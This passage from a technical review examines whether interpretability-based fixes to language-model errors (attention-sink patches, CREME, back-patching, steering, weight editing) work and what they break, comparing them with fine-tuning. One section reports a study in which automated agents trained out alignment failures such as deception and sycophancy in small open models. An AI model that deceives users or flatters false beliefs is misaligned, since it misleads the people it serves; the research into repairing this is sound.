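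| AI2-ARC (school science) | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible, which is fair for LLaMA-2. But Mistral got worse on all five benchmarks, by an average of about 0.7 points. The loss is small, but the explanation doesn't predict it. On ordinary text, the neuron should already be near its normal value after the first token, so the patch should change almost nothing. Perhaps the neuron has some other function in Mistral.

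### Later evidence on attention sinks

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) strongly supports the first half of the explanation, at least for Meta's models. When the researchers forced a token in the middle of a text to attend only to itself in LLaMA-2-7B, it immediately became a new attention sink. They also identified neuron 7890 by its unusually large weights. It is one of the neurons that Yona and colleagues had found using a different method.

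Their experiments explain more exactly what activates the neuron. Attention normally averages the values of many tokens, which evens out the differences between them. A token that attends only to itself isn't averaged with others, so its output varies more. When the team artificially increased this variation, the token became a sink, but multiplying its whole output by the same factor did not make it one. This fits the failure on repeated words, because averaging identical values leaves them unchanged.

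Not every model uses this mechanism. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, removed the special marker that normally opens a text and measured how often attention heads still gave the first token more than 30% of their attention. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure from the third layer onwards stayed at about 95%, so the model forms the sink without the marker. For Mistral-7B-v0.3, the figure across all layers fell from 87% to 2%, so its sink seems to depend on the marker rather than on the first position.

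According to the explanation, if an ordinary word on its own isn't a sink in Mistral, repeated words that come to resemble a word on its own shouldn't become sinks either. But Yona and colleagues found enlarged states for repeated words in an earlier version of Mistral. The two versions may differ, or Mistral may fail for another reason. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that the first-layer behavior they describe was specific to LLaMA-2, so the predicted error may be too.

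Other recent papers are more cautious about the link between repetition and sinks. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that repeated tokens substantially change the pattern of attention sinks. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) finds a similar growth of attention on repeated passages but does not attribute it to the same mechanism. No later study seems to have measured how often the patch works, either on repeated words or on the predicted inputs.

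### Two-step factual questions

A second case involves questions that require two facts. The models in these studies often recalled each fact separately but failed to combine them in a single answer. This case is now mostly of historical interest, because recent leading models can answer many such questions without writing out the intermediate step.

LLaMA-2-7B gave the nationality of C. Auguste Dupin's creator as French. Dupin is a fictional French detective, but his creator, Edgar Allan Poe, was American. In *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) attribute errors like this to the intermediate answer, here "Poe", appearing too weakly or too late inside the model. When they removed traces of the intermediate answer from the middle layers, the right final answer became less likely. Removing traces of randomly chosen tokens had almost no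 effect.

To locate the error, researchers patched activations from the direct question about Poe's nationality into the failed question. Patching attention in layers 18 and 19 at the last token had the largest effect.

Their fix, CREME, changes the matrix that produces the output of this attention layer. Let k be the input to the matrix on the failed question, and let v be its output on the direct question. CREME finds a new matrix that satisfies

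new matrix applied to k = v

while changing the outputs for other inputs as little as possible. Nobody has to supply the right answer, although someone does have to know that the creator is Poe in order to write the direct question.

If the edit makes "the creator of C. Auguste Dupin" work more like "Edgar Allan Poe", it should also help with other questions about Dupin's creator, such as where he died. Li and colleagues tested each edit on an average of 2.6 related questions and 3.4 paraphrases. In LLaMA-2-7B, accuracy rose from 6.3% to 18.3% on the paraphrases and from 29.9% to 38.3% on the related questions. The edits removed about 13% of the errors on paraphrases and 12% on related questions. They carried over to related questions about as well as to paraphrases, as the explanation predicts, but most of the errors remained in both sets.

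A comparison with ROME, the fact-editing method from Meng and colleagues' paper, gives the explanation some further support. ROME receives the right answer and writes it into the model, so it is less likely to help with related questions. In a smaller model, OpenAlpaca-3B, ROME did slightly better than CREME on the source questions. On related questions, CREME raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 361%, compared with 124% for ROME. These averages exaggerate the benefit, because a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as 900%, but the difference is in the predicted direction. CREME also worked much better in layer 19 than in the four other layers the team tried, so location mattered here, unlike in Hase and colleagues' experiments.

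A simpler explanation for the gains on related questions is that the edits may push the model towards answers associated with a particular country, without repairing the intermediate step. The edit about Dupin's creator makes "United States" more likely, and the answer to the related question is "Baltimore". In another example from the paper, the source answer is "Berlin" and the related answer is "German". Asking for the year of Poe's birth would be a better test, since "1809" has no particular connection with the United States.

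Li and colleagues' test on unrelated questions only partly addresses this. It measures whether the source answer becomes more likely where it doesn't belong, such as "United States" in a question about someone else. The average increase for LLaMA-2-7B was 86%, from a baseline of only 0.3%. The test doesn't check whether the model still answers those questions correctly, so it can't rule out the side effects that edits to stored facts often have.

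### Sending information back to earlier layers

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, offer a more specific explanation of the same failures. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model must identify John Lennon and then retrieve Yoko Ono. The researchers found signs of the first step in early layers and of the second in later ones. If the model identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his wife.

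This suggests that a second pass through the early layers could help. In back-patching, researchers take the internal state from a later layer, insert it at an earlier layer in the same token position, and let the model continue from there. Biran and colleagues tested this in six models, on questions each model had answered incorrectly even though it could recall both facts. Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of these answers, depending on the model and the position.

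In these figures, a question counts as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, at least one would succeed on 39% of the questions. Few or no pairs succeed when the state goes into a late layer, but this pattern doesn't show whether the successes were accidental, because a change to a late layer has the least opportunity to alter the answer.

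Biran and colleagues also report that back-patching preserved 100% of the answers that were already right. They count this in the same way, so an answer counts as preserved if at least one pair of layers left it intact. Using the same pair for every question could still change many of these answers.

A fairer test would choose one pair of layers and use it on every question. Li and colleagues ran a similar test when they compared CREME with an existing method that also copies a later state into an earlier layer. For LLaMA-2-7B, they always copied from layer 12 to layer 4, and the share of source questions on which the right answer beat the original wrong one fell from 59.5% to 53.0%. CREME raised it to 87.5%. The high repair rates for back-patching may therefore depend heavily on choosing the layers separately for each question. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching isn't yet practical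 and that having the model write out its reasoning would work far better.

### Corrections from 2025 and 2026

Later studies agree that timing matters but disagree about how. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) examined 568 two-step questions about people, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". LLaMA-2-7B preferred the right answer in 52.3% of cases and the intermediate answer (here, Mozart's mother) in 42.4%. In the failed cases, the late layers retrieve some information about the final answer but strengthen the intermediate answer more. The late layers therefore contain some of the needed knowledge, although the original explanation might suggest they contain none.

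Yu and colleagues turned the idea behind back-patching into a general mechanism that lets lower layers read from higher ones. It improved accuracy on five reasoning datasets in four models. This is better evidence of a usable repair than choosing layers for each question, but weaker evidence for the explanation, because an extra path for information could help a model in many ways.

The idea that useful information arrives too late in a model's computation has also led to a fix for a very different error. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) investigates why models that process both images and text do worse when a task is presented as an image. In these models, the representations of images come to resemble those of text only in later layers, which may be too late for the rest of the computation to use them. Copying the late representations back to earlier layers raised accuracy by an average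 of 4.6 points and closed about 32% of the gap between images and text. But the paper applied the method anew in other models, so the result doesn't show that one fix repairs both errors.

The original explanation fits questions with more steps less well. Biran and colleagues expected models to answer them through similar mechanisms, one step after another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested questions with up to four steps and found that the final answer can become readable before the first intermediate one. For four-step questions in Llama-3-8B, the final answer first appeared at layer 4.2 on average and the first intermediate answer at layer 5.6. Two-step questions did show the order Biran and colleagues had described, so their account may be right only for the cases from which they derived it.

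*Layer-Order Inversion* proposes instead that models recall many possibly relevant facts in early layers and select among them later. On this view, back-patching helps by strengthening the early recall, whether or not a particular step came too late, so its success fits both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers could choose a pair of layers for back-patching using two-step questions, then test the same pair on four-step questions the model gets wrong. They would compare questions where the intermediate answers appear late with those where the answers appear early but weakly. If lateness is the cause, back-patching should work mainly on the first group.

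Timing is unlikely to explain every failure. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models trained on invented facts couldn't combine two of them without writing out the steps, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they had learned earlier. How a model learned the facts evidently matters too, and a fix that only moves information between layers may not help if the model never learned the facts in a form it can combine.

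## What does a fix break?

Fixes often break answers that were right before, and this damage can easily go unnoticed in an average benchmark score. Some interventions break about as many answers as they repair. Even with methods from 2026, edits to stored facts damage other facts about the same subject. The newest methods can, however, prevent the general collapse of the model that used to follow repeated edits.

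### Corrections and disruptions side by side

Basu, Patel and colleagues counted both kinds of change in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026). They gave two open models 400 patient vignettes and asked whether each contained a clinical hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Physicians had judged that 144 did and 256 did not. Steerling-8B flagged 51 of the 144 hazards (35%), and Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 (45%).

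Qwen seemed to contain better information than it used. A probe trained on its internal states separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random hazard above a random benign case, so guessing would give 0.5.

Basu and colleagues tried four ways of correcting the misses. Steerling-8B routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, so they manually set the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder and held its top 20 hazard features at the level typical of detected hazards. For the other two, they subtracted Qwen's average internal state on missed hazards from its average on detected ones, then added the resulting direction either at layer 22, which they had identified with the logit lens, or at layer 23, where the probe performed best.

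| Intervention | Misses corrected | Correct detections broken | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Steerling: hazard concepts raised | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | −5 |
| Steerling: random concepts off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Qwen: autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: layer 22 direction, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
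| Qwen: layer 23 direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: layer 23 direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

The Steerling rows cover only the cases that a physician wrote. Raising Steerling's hazard concepts had almost the same effect as switching them off. If these concepts controlled the answer, the two changes should have pushed it in opposite directions.

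Much of the apparent repair and damage in Steerling may simply be variation between runs. With random concepts switched off, the model flagged 31% of the hazards it had previously missed and 38% of those it had previously caught, so its earlier answer hardly mattered. Basu and colleagues sampled the baseline answers at temperature 1, at which a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. They mention deterministic answers only for the experiments with directions. Running Steerling twice without any intervention would show how much its answers vary.

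The autoencoder result is also hard to interpret. The autoencoder learned from only the 400 cases, and on average 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at once, although the method is supposed to leave only a few active. The intervention may never have taken effect. It replaced the state at layer 14 with an imperfect reconstruction, yet none of the classifications changed, even when the features were doubled or chosen at random. Basu and colleagues suggest instead that later layers compensated for the change.

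The layer 23 direction did best, with a net gain of 15 at strength 10. The team ran out of computing time to test a random control at that strength. At strength 5, the layer 23 direction had a net gain of 10 and a random direction had a net loss of 6, so the choice of direction probably matters. However, the team calculated and tested the layer 23 direction on the same 144 hazards.

### What the count leaves out

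The table omits the benign cases. A direction that makes the model more likely to flag any case as hazardous would catch more hazards but also raise more false alarms. Qwen originally answered 216 of the 256 benign cases correctly, and the paper doesn't report how many of these answers stayed correct under steering. If 15 of them, or 7%, became false alarms, the net gain would disappear.

In routine use, even less damage would cancel it. Only 6% of the real patient messages in the study contained a hazard. Among 1,000 such messages, the best setting would add about six correct detections, assuming the rates in the table apply. There would be almost 800 correct benign answers to protect, so breaking 1% of them would do more harm than good by this count. (A missed emergency is of course worse than a false alarm, so a hospital might still accept the trade.)

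The study also counted many correct detections as misses. It recognized a detection by phrases such as "call your doctor", but the models often addressed the care coordinator instead and recommended contacting the patient's provider. A better parser raises Qwen's sensitivity from 0.451 to 0.729, or from 65 detected hazards to 105. About half of the 79 errors that the team tried to correct were therefore probably correct answers that the original parser didn't recognize.

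Basu and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias the comparison, because the parser treats steered and unsteered answers alike. But they calculated their directions from the difference between "detected" and "missed" cases, so the directions may partly represent word choice. Steering could then "correct" an answer by changing "the patient's provider" to "your doctor".

### Is a readable signal an explanation?

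Better measurements would make these results more reliable, but they wouldn't test a mechanistic explanation of the missed hazards, because nobody proposed one. A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not whether the model uses that information or what stops the information from reaching the answer.

The probe may not have found much medical knowledge. It already reached an AUROC of 0.964 at the first of 28 layers, before the model had done much processing. It could also have done fairly well by recognizing writing style, because a physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. Calling every physician-written case a hazard would give an accuracy of 80% and an AUROC of about 0.83.

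The paper describes a 53-percentage-point gap between the information encoded in Qwen and its behavior, but that figure comes from subtracting a sensitivity from an AUROC, which measure different things. The probe's accuracy was about 96%, and the model's was 70% with the original parser.

Even a perfectly accurate probe can suggest the wrong fix. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a direction separated real from invented entities without error from layer 5 onwards, but steering along it made the model fabricate more. The paper traces this to a mechanism that copies the name in the question and outweighs the signal that the entity is invented. That mechanism comes closer to explaining the error, and it suggests weakening the copying instead.

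A signal can also be a poor target for a fix because of how it is useful to the model. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from others with 71.6% accuracy, modestly better than the 66.7% from always guessing the more common kind. None of 29 steering settings produced a meaningful gain on 1,273 questions. Steering did work on refusals, which suggests the code was sound.

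Liu then erased the direction associated with the failures. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points, while erasing ten random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. The direction therefore affects the model's answers, but it overlaps heavily with whatever separates right answers from wrong ones in general. The probe's confidence on a question also did not correlate with whether steering helped on that question.

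### Facts connected to an edited fact

Researchers have tested side effects more systematically for edits to stored facts. If an edit changes the team that Lionel Messi plays for, the model should also update the league he plays in, but not his nationality. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls the changes that follow from an edit its ripple effects.

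Their benchmark, RippleEdits, asks six kinds of question. Four require a new answer:

- a fact that follows logically, such as a new sibling also having the edited person as a sibling
- a fact about the new answer, such as the sibling's profession
- a question that reaches the edited person indirectly, such as "the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records" after an edit to Prince's siblings
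- the same question about Prince under his full name

The other two check that Prince's existing siblings and unrelated facts about him, such as who his mother is, stay the same.

Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods and counted only edits that had worked. Average scores ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the model, the method and the type of fact. The edits nearly always carried over to other names for the same subject, but much less reliably to facts that required reasoning.

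Of the questions GPT-2 XL had answered correctly before an edit about other facts on the same subject, it still answered only 34–39% correctly afterward. When the model failed a RippleEdits question after a ROME edit, it kept its old answer in only 20–27% of cases. Otherwise it gave a new wrong answer or avoided answering, for example by calling the answer "a mystery".

Three years later, this problem is smaller but far from solved. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J, a model from 2021. On average, the methods updated 62.5% of the facts that should have changed and broke 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit, which restricts its edits to protect existing knowledge, broke the most, at 71.2%.

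On LLaMA-3-8B, Huang and colleagues' method scored 72.4% on keeping unrelated facts about the edited subject, up from 58.7% for the best earlier method. It plans each edit together with its neighboring facts and rejects about 4% of edits as too risky. These scores come from a sequence of 839 edits, so some of the damage may have accumulated. But single edits also do harm. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports single-edit scores of 41–65% on the same criterion for LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5. Each of those scores covers only the edits that worked, so they aren't strictly comparable.

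Huang and colleagues found that an edit does more damage when the edited layer represents the edited fact and its neighbors similarly, and when the neighboring facts lie close together. This makes sense if one weight matrix stores many facts, because a change that affects one input will also affect similar inputs.

Repairing a bug may do less damage than these tests suggest. Many of the tested edits insert false facts, which conflict with what else the model has learned about the subject, while a repair usually restores a true one. But RippleEdits gets its list of what should change from a database and hand-written logical rules. A team repairing a bug has to derive that list from its explanation of the bug, so the list may be wrong.

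### Many repairs to one model

A team that repairs bugs by editing weights will probably make more than one edit. By 2024, researchers had found that repeated edits made models forget earlier edits and eventually lose basic language ability, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*. In their own tests on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit and the older method MEMIT both failed after about 2,000 edits, made one at a time.

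Code models can also collapse after successive edits. In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025), four methods, including ROME and MEMIT, left models able to solve almost no test problems. One edited model just repeated "def", the word that starts a function in Python. GRACE, which stores corrections separately instead of changing the original weights, did best.

Liu and colleagues explain the collapse by how far the weights can drift. They prove upper limits on the size of an edited weight matrix after t edits, where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the edits:

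- each edit calculated on its own: original size + a × t
- each edit calculated so as to protect earlier ones: original size + b × (1 + log t)
- all edits calculated together from the original weights: original size + b

The first limit grows without bound because each edit adds another change on top of the last, while calculating all edits together produces a single compromise between them. Liu and colleagues derive an update that applies edits one by one but gives the same weights as the joint calculation, at least when the edits to different layers don't depend on each other. These are worst-case limits, but the weights in their experiments drifted in the same order.

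In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add that general abilities depend on a few dominant directions in the weight matrices, which repeated edits gradually disrupt. Protecting those directions substantially preserved general abilities in tests of up to 20,000 edits. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that after 10,000 edits, the model performed close to its unedited level on most general tasks.

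These successes depend on the kind of edit. *ManiEdit* (2026) reports that when the new information was free text instead of short facts, two older methods reduced Qwen2.5-7B to near-zero accuracy on three language tasks after 100 edits. The paper's own method kept accuracy within 1–2% of the original for 500 edits.

A fix can preserve a model's general ability without preserving nearby facts. The table shows Qwen3-8B's performance, in percent, with the method from Liu and colleagues.

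| Measure | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Edited facts, original wording | 98.8 | 91.3 |
| Edited facts, new wording | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| Facts that should stay unchanged | 11.3 | 8.8 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 72.5 | 70.5 |

The score for facts that should stay unchanged fell by about a fifth, while MMLU fell by about 3%. Without a score for the unedited model, we can't tell how much damage the first 1,000 edits did. The drop in MMLU could be due to chance. Every general score in the experiment is a multiple of half a point, so the tests probably had about 200 questions each, and a two-point drop would be only four answers.

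### How an average hides damage

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a model answers half of them correctly. The standard error of its accuracy is

√(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of questions) = √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors, or 3.1 points, in each direction. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates a standard error of 4 points for HumanEval's 164 questions, so the interval there extends about 8 points each way.

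Suppose 20 of the 1,000 questions ask for a country's best-known city, and the model originally gets all 20 right. Removing head B, from the toy model of the Sydney error, makes it get all 20 wrong. Accuracy falls from 50% to 48%, which is within the margin of 3.1 points, as would be a drop caused by up to 31 new errors. If the scores before and after the fix came from two different sets of 1,000 questions, the margin for the difference would be 4.4 points, which would cover up to 43 new errors.

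So the fix could destroy an ability and still count as harmless. If 2% of a million daily questions needed that ability, the fix would cause 20,000 new errors a day. Even a large benchmark would show no loss if it had no such questions. The reassuring benchmark results for RASTEER, RESCUE and the repeated-token patch therefore make broad damage unlikely, but they can't rule out damage to a small class of questions.

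The real margins are often wider. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small. With errors that size, a reported margin of 3 points should be between 5 and 7.5 points.

Accuracy would also stay at 50% if the fix broke those 20 answers and repaired 20 others. Similarly, in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that when a model is compressed by storing its weights less precisely, many answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right even when total accuracy hardly changes.

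*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) measures this across 1,707 comparisons. The median share of answers that changed between right and wrong was 12.0%, but the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. A model that matched both medians and lost accuracy would have broken about 7.1% of all answers and repaired 4.9%.

### Pairing the questions and choosing the neighbors

The first remedy is to ask the same questions before and after the fix and compare the answers one by one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such paired comparisons because they remove the noise that comes from some questions being harder than others. Only answers that change add to the uncertainty:

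standard error of the difference ≈ √(answers repaired + answers broken) ÷ number of questions

In the example with 20 broken answers and none repaired, this gives about 0.45 points. The estimated loss is 2 points, give or take 0.9, which is clearly more than chance. This extra precision doesn't require any new questions.

Even with pairing, 20 repairs and 20 disruptions average to zero, so researchers need to report the repair rate and the disruption rate separately, then read the broken answers to see whether they have something in common. If the model samples its answers, they should also compare two runs of the unmodified model to see how many answers change without the fix. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that this sampling noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging several answers to each question also helps.

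The second remedy is a test set of the questions most at risk. If a fix breaks 5% of the answers in a neighboring class, testing 100 questions from that class that the model previously answered correctly has a 99% chance of revealing at least one broken answer. A general benchmark with 20 such questions would show only one error on average. If none of the 100 answers breaks, the true disruption rate for the class is probably below 3%.

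It is less obvious which neighbors to test. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods for making a model forget dangerous biology, using automatically generated questions at increasing distances in meaning from that topic. All eight did the most damage close to the topic, and the damage faded with distance. This supports testing close neighbors first, at least for that kind of intervention.

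Choosing test prompts by closeness in meaning can miss some of the damage, since two unrelated facts can share the same internal components. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) instead predicts which facts an edit will disturb from how much their internal representations overlap. On average, its predictions had a 62% higher rank correlation with the observed damage than those of an earlier gradient-based method. A team removing head B could do something similar by searching a large collection of prompts for those on which the head is most active. Besides questions about cities, these might include questions about a country's best-known athlete or dish, which the team would be unlikely to think of from the wording of the bug.

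## Do mechanism-based fixes beat fine-tuning and prompting?

Mechanism-based fixes don't reliably beat fine-tuning or prompting. On math problems, fine-tuning only the components that favor correct reasoning beat LoRA in two models and lost to it in two others. Switching off 100 neurons removed about two-thirds of the errors in which a model answers in the wrong language, while ordinary fine-tuning removed nearly all of them. Choosing the right components usually improved a fix by at most a few percentage points.

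Comparing a mechanism-based fix with fine-tuning or prompting conflates the usefulness of the fix with the truth of the explanation behind it. The choice of baseline mostly determines which of the two the comparison tests.

### What a fair contest needs

A fair comparison gives every method the same failing examples, about the same tuning effort, and the same tests on held-out cases, related errors and near neighbors. If a team tries 14 steering strengths but only one prompt, steering may do better just because it was tuned more.

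The table lists four rivals and what a mechanism-based fix shows by beating them.

| Rival | What a win over it supports |
|---|---|
| A better prompt | The fix is worth the trouble of changing the model's internals |
| Few-shot examples (a few correct answers placed in the prompt) | The fix does more than show the model what is wanted |
| Ordinary fine-tuning or LoRA | The fix makes better use of the failing examples than general-purpose training |
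| Fine-tuning of randomly chosen weights | The explanation picked the right place |

Only random weights isolate the value of the location. Fine-tuning a few located weights differs from LoRA in several ways at once, since it changes fewer numbers, changes them in a different form and may need a different learning rate (the size of each training step). Changing fewer numbers can reduce overfitting and collateral damage wherever those numbers are. With the placebo for localized fine-tuning, in which a team trains equally many random weights in the same way, only the location differs. The gain then splits into two parts:

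total gain = (random weights − unmodified model) + (chosen weights − random weights)

The part in the first brackets is the effect of training almost anywhere in the model, and the rest is the additional effect of the location. The team should repeat the random draw several times, because a single draw may be lucky.

### How much the location adds

In *LoFiT*, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) made this comparison for attention heads. Their method trains a scaling factor for every head and keeps the 3% of heads with the largest factors. It then discards the factors and trains a vector to add to the output of each chosen head. They tested it on three models and three tasks (common misconceptions, family relationships and reasoning from made-up facts), with at most 500 training examples per task.

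Average accuracy was about 38% before training, 69.4% after training random heads and 73.4% after training the chosen ones. Random heads therefore gave almost 90% of the gain, and training the chosen heads instead added four points. The choice of heads may matter more for any real repair than this comparison shows, because the models had no prior training in following instructions. Whichever heads were trained, part of what the models learned was probably just how to answer in the expected form.

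The advantage also varied by task, averaging about six points on misconceptions and five on made-up facts, but only half a point on family relationships.

A second comparison supports the location more strongly. On the misconceptions task, Llama 2-13B scored 56.7% with heads chosen for that task, 54.3% with random heads, and 49.0% and 51.2% with heads chosen for the other two tasks. If the method just picked heads that are easy to train, heads chosen for other tasks should have done at least as well as random ones. So the chosen heads seem to be specific to the task. However, *LoFiT* doesn't propose what they compute, and it finds them by training on the task, so the result supports only a claim about location.

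Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, applied localized training to math errors that arose in ordinary training. Their method has three steps:

1. It collects a right and a wrong solution to the same problem from the model and finds the token that sends the wrong one astray. In one problem, the text "6 girls were absent, but" leads to the right answer if the model continues with "the" and to a wrong one if it continues with "no".
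2. It searches for a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons that favor the right token at that point when their outputs are doubled.
3. It fine-tunes only those components to prefer the right token.

The explanation behind this resembles the one behind RASTEER: the model contains components that favor the right answer, but others outweigh them. The table shows accuracy on 2,000 test problems. "All components" means the same training on the same decisive tokens, applied to every component instead of only the located ones.

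| Model | Unmodified | Located components | All components | LoRA | Share located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 85.0% | 0.17% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 57.9% | 1.59% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 79.7% | 0.44% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 74.6% | 0.25% |

Training the located components removed between 17% and 38% of the errors. Training all components did just as well, with an average gain 0.3 points higher, less than the variation between runs. Finding the decisive token mattered much more than locating the components. When the team instead used the first token where the two solutions differ, often just a comma or a full stop, the average gain from the located components fell from 7.2 points to 3.2.

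This doesn't refute the explanation, because training all components also changes the located ones, and those could be responsible for the whole gain. But it does show that the repair didn't require knowing the location. Training an equally small random set of components would have been a better test of whether the location is right, but Prakash and colleagues didn't do this.

Training only the located components may still help to limit damage. With the cruder choice of tokens, training all components lowered Gemma-2-9B's score on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, by 4.0 points, compared with 0.4 for training only the located ones. With the better tokens, neither version lost more than 0.6 points on any of four general measures, while LoRA's largest loss was 2.0. The test covers all 100 problem templates, but the training problems came only from those on which the model scored below 80%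 (26 of them for Gemma-2-9B). Most of the errors were therefore probably in templates that the methods had trained on, so the experiment provides little evidence about which method would do best on new wordings.

### How hard the rival tried

A poor LoRA setup may partly explain the two wins over LoRA. Prakash and colleagues tried eight learning rates per model, and five of them lowered OLMo-2-7B's accuracy by about 8 points or more. For Gemma-2-9B, accuracy fell from 85.0% at the best rate to 66.8% at the next higher one. When most learning rates leave a model less accurate than it was before training, the training examples or the other settings are probably a poor fit for it. LoRA's collapse on Llama in the RESCUE experiments raises the same doubt.

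The training signal also differed, since LoRA learned from the training problems and the localized method learned from single decisive tokens. The paper argues that there were too few of those tokens to train LoRA properly. That concern is reasonable, but we still don't know how LoRA would have done with them.

Fine-tuning can do far better when someone puts in the effort. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train ten failures out of small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and making claims that a source doesn't support. Nobody planted these failures, so they are closer to the bugs of interest here than a model organism's quirks are.

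For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again. An automatic check rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability. The team kept another benchmark hidden from the agents to test generalization.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the held-out benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, in nearly all cases, to simulated conversations designed to provoke the failure. When the agents optimized for a single benchmark, the result did not generalize. Varied examples seem to matter for fine-tuning, as varied tests did for automated program repair.

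The rules allowed any training intervention, including ones that use a model's internals, but didn't require explaining the failure. Only behavior counted towards the score. The results therefore show that a search guided by behavior can find fixes that generalize, but they don't support any particular account of why the models failed.

They also show how much equal effort matters. Anthropic, an AI company, reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers' ideas. But the humans could not revise their ideas after submitting them, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Taking the maximum of so many noisy scores also exaggerates the result somewhat. Beating a few LoRA runs therefore doesn't show that a mechanism-based fix would beat the best of 150, and a fix that loses to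 the best of 150 may have lost only because it had fewer attempts.

### Answers in the wrong language

Llama3-8B often replies in English to a question in another language. This bug is a good case for comparison because it arose in ordinary training and a version of the model fine-tuned on many languages already existed. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) proposes an explanation for the bug and compares a fix based on that explanation with the fine-tuned version.

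They used a refined form of the logit lens to track how tokens ranked at each layer. In the middle layers, English tokens dominated whether or not the final answer was in the right language. In the last few layers, tokens of the intended language overtook English in successful answers but not in failed ones. The explanation is that the model works internally in a mostly English form and sometimes fails to convert the result at the end.

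Nie and colleagues then looked for MLP neurons that promote the first token in the wrong language, and set 100 of them (about 0.02% of the model's MLP neurons) to zero. The table shows the percentage of lines in the right language.

| Language | Unmodified | 100 neurons off | Multilingual fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 74 | 97 | 100 |
| Italian | 40 | 95 | 100 |
| Chinese | 24 | 89 | 94 |
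| German | 23 | 81 | 100 |
| Japanese | 17 | 50 | 96 |
| Korean | 24 | 40 | 100 |
| Average of 14 languages | 36 | 78 | 98 |

The fix removed about 65% of the errors, and fine-tuning removed about 97%. The two came within five points of each other in only three of the 14 languages, though the paper describes them as on par for most.

The neuron-based fix also depends on fine-tuning. To choose which neurons to switch off, the team compared the original model with the fine-tuned one and took the neurons whose importance fell most. Anyone who can do this already has a model that works better. The best method that didn't use the fine-tuned model was to add up each neuron's importance across the failed answers and switch off the top 100. This raised accuracy to 67%, still a large improvement.

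Switching off the 100 neurons that most often ranked as important had no effect, so the repair doesn't come from silencing just any 100 neurons that seem involved. The fix also carried over between sets of questions. When neurons were chosen using one set and tested on another, average accuracy rose from 39.9% to 74.3%.

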